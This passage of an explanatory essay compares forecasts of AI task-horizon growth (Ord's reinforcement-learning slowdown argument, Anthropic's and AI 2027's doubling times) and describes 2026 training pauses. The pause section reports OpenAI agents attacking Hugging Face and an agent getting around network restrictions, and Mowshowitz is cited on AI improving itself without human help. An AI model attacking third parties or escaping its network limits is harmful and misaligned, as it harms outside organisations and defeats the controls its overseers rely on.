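Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. His argument, set out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), is based on how much computing reinforcement learning uses. When reinforcement learning used 1% of a model's training computing, a company could increase that share tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The rapid gains since 2024 would then be partly a one-off, like the energy that chip designers saved by using shorter numbers. Because this argument gives a specific mechanism and a rough date, it is better evidence than the general observation that exponentials end.

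Anthropic expects the trend to continue for now. *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months and said that, if this holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take people weeks. Going from 16 hours to two working weeks takes a little over two doublings, so the forecast requires the trend to last only about another year. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a similar doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 update. In the original scenario, AI would by now be completing tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that this overstates the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reads METR's study as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, though he allows that bottlenecks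 might appear.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem. Anthropic's requires two or three more doublings, which could happen even if Ord's slowdown began in 2027. A forecast of year-long tasks by the end of 2027 is much more vulnerable to a slowdown. It requires seven doublings at the fastest rate anyone has fitted, and it would fail if growth slowed only to its average since 2019.

### Pauses in training

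In 2026 companies also stopped some training by choice. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

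Neither physics nor a shortage of money caused these pauses, and extrapolating chips or budgets would not have predicted them. They were also short. With an 89-day doubling time, a two-week delay leaves the horizon about 10% lower than it would have been. By November, researchers were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

A longer, coordinated slowdown could matter far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. If an agreement lengthened the doubling time from 89 to 178 days, AI would reach a 2,000-hour task horizon about 1.7 years later. That is almost as large a change as fitting the trend from 2019 instead of 2024.
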